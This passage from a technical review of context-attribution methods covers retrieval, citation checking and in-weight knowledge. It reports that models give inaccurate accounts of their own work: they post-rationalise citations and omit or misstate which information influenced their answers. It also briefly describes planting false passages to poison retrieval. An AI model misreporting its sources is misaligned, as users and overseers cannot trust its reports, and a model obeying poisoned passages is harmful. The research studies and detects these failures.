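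Researchers can also use attention to select a set of passages and ablation to confirm that the set as a whole matters. On Natural Questions, Wang and colleagues planted three passages with the same false claim, and the model gave the false answer in 49 per cent of cases. After they removed the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, the figure was 4 per cent, about the same as the 6 per cent without any planted text.

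Ablation cannot show which of several copies the model read. Yuan and colleagues note that masking one copy, the other or both does not answer this question, because the model can use whichever copy remains. Attention weights can help answer it, since they record where each head read from during the original run.

Huang and Chan compared attribution methods using a variant of the test that removes the content of words while freezing the attention weights at their original values. This variant might also provide a check when applied to copies. The model can't shift attention to another copy, so removing the one it had relied on should change the output. That would give evidence that AT2's masking of every head can't provide about the causal role of the weights.

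### Facts the model already knows

Ablating context can't remove a fact that is also stored in the model's weights. In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues at Aalto University tested what happens to attribution scores in this case. They fine-tuned three models on one collection of cybersecurity texts and kept another collection out of the training. Each of their 1,987 multiple-choice questions came with six segments of context, three based on each collection. Without any context, fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 42.2 to 76.6 per cent and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8 to 96.8 per cent, so the models had learned the material.

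The study covered ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley, a method that compares the model's internal vectors for the answer and the context. Trinh and colleagues ranked the segments before and after fine-tuning and measured how well the two rankings agreed with rank-biased overlap:

$$\text{RBO} = (1 - \rho) \sum_{d \ge 1} \rho^{\,d-1} A_d$$

where $A_d$ is the share of the top $d$ segments that the rankings have in common. They set $\rho$ to 0.5, which puts most of the weight on the first few places. Identical rankings score 1.

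The results ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orders of six segments would score about 0.32 on average, so the least stable rankings were barely better than chance. The most stable rankings may have changed only modestly, because swapping only the top two segments lowers the score to 0.5.

Trinh and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a model on a fact should not change a faithful score, since the segment containing that fact still supports the answer. Someone who defines influence as the effect of removal would expect the score to change, because the fine-tuned model depends less on the context.

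Some of the instability may have other causes. The segments were probably often interchangeable. On Qwen3-32B before fine-tuning, supplying only the segment that ContextCite ranked first recovered 57 per cent of the accuracy gained from the full context, but removing that segment lost only 7 per cent of the gain. Small changes in the model can easily reorder segments like these. The study didn't include a control model fine-tuned on unrelated text, which would have shown how much fine-tuning alone disturbs the rankings.

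Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which segments came from the training texts and which were new. They assumed that if removing a segment hardly mattered, the segment repeated something the model had learned. Their best accuracy was 52 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. This is a clear reason not to read a low score as a sign of in-weight knowledge. It is weaker evidence that the scores measure influence poorly, because the test used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without context. The model didn't need the new segments for those answers either, so there was little reason for them to score higher.

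Trinh and colleagues also criticise the top-k drop and the LDS for favouring methods built on removal. The criticism is sound, because leave-one-out directly measures the top-1 drop and ContextCite is fitted to much the same quantity that the LDS evaluates. With Llama-3-8B, ContextCite had an LDS of 0.87 to 0.97 on three datasets, compared with 0.12 to 0.39 for TokenShapley. Their own measure combines the stability of the rankings with the effect of the top segments on the model's accuracy. By that measure, TokenShapley came first on Qwen3-8B when each method selected three segments. However, they calculated it on the cybersecurity questions and the LDS on other datasets, which may explain part of the difference.

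They did not test AT2, so extending their findings to it is an inference. AT2 learns its coefficients from the effects of removing passages, and those effects shrink when the model has already learned a fact. But the attention weights come from an ordinary run, and a model may keep attending to a passage whose content it has learned. After fine-tuning, scores based on the answer's probability fell, while those of TokenShapley, which uses internal vectors, changed only slightly. If AT2 behaves like TokenShapley, it will give high scores to some passages whose removal changes nothing. Those scores would incorrectly predict the effects of ablation, though they might correctly show where the model had read the fact.

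## Using influence scores to check a model's citations

Readers usually assume that a cited passage supports the sentence and that the model took the sentence from it. Influence scores can test the second assumption, but a person or an entailment model has to check separately whether the passage supports the sentence.

### Four combinations of influence and support

A cited passage may have influenced a sentence, support it, do both or do neither:

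| Relation to the sentence | Example | Influence score | Check of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenced and supports it | The model takes "May 2019" from the council notice and cites the notice | high | passes |
| Influenced but doesn't support it | The model mistakes the newsletter's handover date for the reopening date, writes "April 2019" and cites the newsletter | high | fails |
| Supports it but had no influence | The model learned the date in training and cites the council notice | low | passes |
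| Neither | The model learned in training that Berlin is Germany's capital and cites a page about Berlin's nightlife | low | fails |

The nightlife example comes from Wallat and colleagues, who suggest that a model may choose such a page simply because it contains the word "Berlin".

An influence score helps most when the model has misread something. An entailment model would show only that the newsletter doesn't support "April 2019", while a high influence score for the handover sentence would also show where the error came from. The score also helps in deciding what to correct. If the cited passage influenced the sentence but doesn't support it, the sentence itself is suspect. If the passage had no influence, the sentence may be true and only the citation may need replacing.

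Low scores are harder to interpret because they can result from duplicate passages or reasoning text as well as from knowledge stored in the model's weights. A low score for a passage that supports the sentence is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the citation is misleading.

### Citations to passages the model didn't use

Wallat and colleagues tested Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", added each phrase to a different document and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases if that document was chosen at random, 57 per cent if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 per cent if the model had cited it for something else.

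Wallat and colleagues interpret these citations as post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then looks for supporting text. The experiment shows that a bare phrase can be enough for a model to cite a passage. But the model could have taken the fact from the original passage and then added an unnecessary citation, so the percentages don't measure how often it answered from memory.

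Abbas and colleagues come closer to measuring this with their false-fact test. Among answers that gave either the original or the false value, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the original, from memory, in 1.2 per cent, Qwen2.5-14B in 13.3 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B in 15.7 per cent. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters added citations to 89 to 100 per cent of these answers from memory, about the same share as for answers taken from the passages.

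These rates depend on how implausible the false value is. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original value in 4.6 per cent of cases when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and in 16.3 per cent when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model that normally uses a passage may still reject an absurd date, so the higher figures probably overstate how often models ignore their sources.

Ablation scores detected these answers poorly. On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite with 64 ablations had an AUROC of 0.507, hardly better than guessing. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models. Abbas and colleagues did not test attention-based scores.

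Models can also fail to cite passages that influenced them. In a case study from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model cited exactly the two documents that HotpotQA marks as evidence. Removing one of them had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the set of citations. The case study covers only one question, and its measure counts a change in the citations as influence even if the answer stays the same.

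### Attention scores as a source of citations

If attention shows which passages a model drew on, it might also produce better citations than the model writes itself. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, tested this after separating response failures, where the answer is wrong and so no citation could support it, from citation failures, where the answer is right but the citations are incomplete. For example, a model asked about a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo should cite both the document that says Kinshasa is the capital and the one that reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004.

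Their benchmark, CiteControl, combines four datasets with known answers and known evidence, and supplies about 20 documents per question:

- RepliQA: the answer appears word for word in one document.
- BoolQ-M: one document settles a yes-or-no question. Fictional names replace real ones, so models can't rely on what they learned in training.
- MuSiQue: the answer requires a chain of two to four documents.
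- NeoQA: the answer requires two invented news articles, either linked in a chain or compared to find the time between two events.

The main measure, filtered recall, ignores questions the model answered wrongly:

$$R_k^f = \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{i \in F} \frac{|E_i^{(k)} \cap E_i^*|}{|E_i^*|}$$

where $F$ is the set of correctly answered questions, $E_i^*$ is the evidence for question $i$, and $E_i^{(k)}$ holds the first $k$ citations. The limit $k$ is one more than the number of evidence documents. A model that answers the Kinshasa question correctly but cites only the report of the coup scores 0.5. The filter can matter a great deal. Qwen3-32B's recall on MuSiQue was 62.5 per cent over all questions and 76.1 per cent over those it answered correctly.

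Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models. Those with more than 3 billion parameters cited almost perfectly when an answer needed only one document, but even GPT-5.2 reached only 87.0 per cent on MuSiQue and 93.8 per cent on NeoQA. When an answer needed a chain of documents, models usually cited the one containing the answer but often left out the earlier documents in the chain.

They then compared the models' own citations with three attention scores in the Citention framework. ICR (in-context re-ranking), originally a way to reorder search results, here averages attention across all heads. QRHead averages only the 16 or 32 heads that best find relevant documents in 150 training examples, and AT2 weights heads by its learned coefficients. All three measure attention from the answer to the documents. Another comparison used Dragon, a neural search model that receives the question and the answer.

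Two further datasets were used to test whether the attention scores transfer to new material: QASPER, which has questions about scientific articles, and GovReport, which asks for summaries of government reports. Their columns give the percentage of statements that an entailment model judged to be supported by the two highest-scoring passages. The other columns show filtered recall.

| Model | Citations from | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA | QASPER | GovReport |
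|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | the model itself | 99.6 | 99.3 | 54.3 | 61.6 | 46.3 | 59.0 |
| | ICR | 100.0 | 89.6 | 61.7 | 60.6 | 67.4 | 83.8 |
| | QRHead | 99.9 | 99.9 | 71.1 | 78.2 | 67.7 | 85.0 |
| | AT2 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 72.7 | 57.6 | 67.9 | 84.9 |
| | Dragon | 99.6 | 100.0 | 71.8 | 68.6 | 62.5 | 80.9 |
| | all methods combined | 99.9 | 100.0 | 80.9 | 86.0 | 65.1 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | the model itself | 98.6 | 99.8 | 68.0 | 80.8 | 62.6 | 43.6 |
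| | ICR | 99.8 | 38.0 | 55.4 | 42.5 | 59.1 | 50.9 |
| | QRHead | 99.9 | 44.1 | 70.5 | 51.8 | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| | AT2 | 100.0 | 94.4 | 73.2 | 52.2 | 69.4 | 66.4 |
| | Dragon | 99.6 | 100.0 | 74.5 | 69.4 | 63.3 | 59.6 |
| | all methods combined | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.9 | 87.2 | 69.9 | 64.2 |

Buchmann and Gurevych report that attention-based citation scored at least 10 per cent higher on average than the models' own citations on the transfer datasets. QRHead achieved this on all six models tested, and its smallest gain was on Qwen3-32B, where the score rose from 55.9 to 61.7. On that model, AT2 gained about 7.5 per cent, and ICR scored 35.6, below the model's own citations.

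Some of the improvement may come from citing more passages. On the transfer datasets, the attention methods always supply two passages per statement, while a model may write one citation or none. On CiteControl, the methods supply one more passage than the correct number, and the extra one doesn't lower recall. The correct number wouldn't be available in practice, so a working system would need a threshold for selecting passages.

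Attention did badly when the answer was just "yes" or "no", which gives the method little text to trace. On BoolQ-M, ICR found the evidence for only 15.0 per cent of Qwen3-32B's correct answers, while the model's own citations identified it for 99.9 per cent. Attention also did badly on chains of documents, because it tended to find the document containing the answer and miss the earlier ones. Dragon was better at finding those earlier documents, probably because they share words with the question.

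These weaknesses partly offset each other. A weighted sum of the model's own citations, the three attention scores and two search methods had the highest average over the six datasets for every model. On Qwen3-32B, it raised the average from 76.8 to 81.3. It didn't score highest on every dataset. For QASPER and GovReport, Buchmann and Gurevych refitted its weights to the entailment model's judgements.

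Hiding the reasoning text while computing attention also improved the Qwen models' results. The answer can then attend only to the documents, the rest of the prompt, and its own text. This helps find supporting passages, but the attention no longer comes from the computation that produced the answer. For example, if the model took a date in the answer from a reasoning step, the scores show what it would have attended to without that step.

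All six columns measure support. Restricting CiteControl to correct answers also removes most cases where a model misread a passage, so the passages that influenced the remaining answers usually support them. The results show that attention can find good citations, but not that it can detect a citation to a passage the model never used. Knowledge from training doesn't necessarily make citations look worse either, since models cited better on MuSiQue questions they could answer without any documents.

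### What leads a model to write a citation

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that produce the citation marker. They asked the model simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. They then used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into the other, and measured how this changed the likelihood of an opening bracket, which begins a citation, relative to a full stop.

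Citing seems to require many components to act together, and no single component controlled it. Disrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60 per cent of the model's preference for citing, but restoring any one head typically recovered only 10 to 30 per cent.

One important signal was a match between names. The first layer's feed-forward block processed "Uganda" in the document, and later layers linked it to "Uganda" in the question. Changing the internal values at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or prevent the citation, even though both runs used the same question. The values at the answer word, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a model may produce its citation through a shallow process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

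They did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they have not shown that the two processes are separate. The choice of irrelevant documents also limits the conclusion, because these documents described the same kind of fact about something else, and matching names was enough to tell them from the relevant ones. A document that named Uganda but didn't give its capital would test whether the model checks more than the name.

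The components they found affect citation. Strengthening them by 20 per cent restored over 90 per cent of missing citations on the simple questions, and weakening another set by 40 per cent removed 9 of 13 spurious citations. On 6,808 HotpotQA questions, the same strengthening raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1 to 2.4 per cent, so almost all answers still failed to do so.

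These results suggest that anyone using attention to check citations should compute scores for the words of the claim, excluding the citation marker. Scores for the marker would help explain why the model cited a document, which may differ from why it made the claim.

A citation can still be correct when there are signs that the model drew on knowledge stored in its weights. *FACTUM* (2026) uses the model's internal signals to detect citations that don't support their claims. It found that correct citations came with stronger contributions from the feed-forward blocks, which it associates with recalling knowledge. Its detector improved on earlier ones by up to 37.5 per cent in AUC, but it tests whether the cited passage supports the claim, not whether the passage influenced the generated text.

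### Checking "from the source" and "my inference" labels

Some systems ask a model to say how it arrived at each sentence, for example by labeling it "from the source" or "my inference". Each label implies something about both influence (which material the model used) and meaning (whether the sentence goes beyond what the passages state).

*GenProve* (Wei, Wang et al., 2026) measured how well models describe the relation in meaning between an answer and its sources. Models had to link each sentence of an answer to source sentences and label each link as quotation, compression (a summary) or inference (a conclusion that follows from the source). A link counted as correct only if the document, sentence and label all matched the reference. GPT-5 had an F1 score of 17.9, GLM-4.5 had 44.6, and a Qwen3-8B model trained for the task had 51.2. Models did much worse on inference than on quotation.

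*Did the Model Use That?* tested how accurately models report which information influenced their answers. Eleven leading models ended each answer with a line naming the information they had relied on, and the researchers checked this line by removing the information to see whether the answer changed. Nine of the models cited a user's suggestion in only 1 to 31 per cent of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini cited it in 71 per cent of those cases, but also in 65 per cent of cases where it had made no difference. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on both kinds of case, was at most 0.66, compared with 0.50 for chance. Training four smaller models on the results of such removals raised their balanced accuracy to between 0.85 and 0.90. The trained models still sometimes failed to cite information they had used, and in 32 of 50 such omissions that the researchers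 examined, the model presented an answer that depended on the supplied information as its own knowledge.

The right test for a label depends on how the label is defined. *CiteEval* (2025) classes a sentence as the model's own knowledge only if nothing in the query, the passages or the rest of the answer contains or implies it. A sentence the model wrote from memory therefore counts as retrieved if a passage confirms it. Testing whether a label correctly identifies what influenced the model requires cases where the origin is known, such as the paired examples in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), which force a model to use either the context or its stored knowledge.

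None of these studies compared source and inference labels with attention or gradient scores, so the following table is based on reasoning about what the scores would indicate, not on measurements.

| Scores | Labelled "from the source" | Labelled "my inference" |
|---|---|---|
| One passage is high | Fits if the passage states the claim; if not, the model may have misread it | The model may have restated the passage's own conclusion, or combined the passage with in-weight knowledge |
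| Several passages share the score | The passages may repeat the claim, or the model may have combined them | Fits if the claim follows from the passages together and none states it alone |
| All passages are low | The model may have used in-weight knowledge, or the fact may have reached the answer through reasoning text | The model may have reasoned from its earlier sentences or from in-weight knowledge |

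A sound inference from two passages can produce any of these patterns. Suppose the model outputs "The bridge to Harle Mill reopened in May 2019" and labels it an inference. The visitor guide identifies the bridge, and the council notice gives the date. If the sentence depended on both passages, they should share the score. If the model could identify the bridge without the guide, removing the guide would change little and only the notice would score high, as it would for a plain restatement. If an earlier reasoning step had combined the two facts, both passages could score low.

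Even a shared score is ambiguous, because two copies of the same fact can produce it too. Suppose the sentence has a logit of 1.386 when the model has what it needs and −1.386 otherwise:

| | Two copies of one fact, either sufficient | Guide and notice, both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with both passages | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Logit with one removed | 1.386 | −1.386 |
| Logit with both removed | −1.386 | −1.386 |
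| ContextCite coefficient for each, without the penalty | 1.386 | 1.386 |

ContextCite gives the same scores in both cases, because random ablations keep the other premise as often as they remove the other copy. AT2 adds up one score per passage, so it can't represent the difference either. Removing one passage at a time distinguishes the two cases, since the logit stays the same for copies and falls by 2.773 for premises. Scoring "Harle Mill" and "May 2019" separately might also help by linking each part of the sentence to a different passage.

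None of these tests can establish that an inference is sound. If the model had written "Harle Mill reopened in May 2019," it might have used the same two passages in the same way, and their scores might have been the same. But the passages say only that the bridge reopened, and the mill may never have closed.
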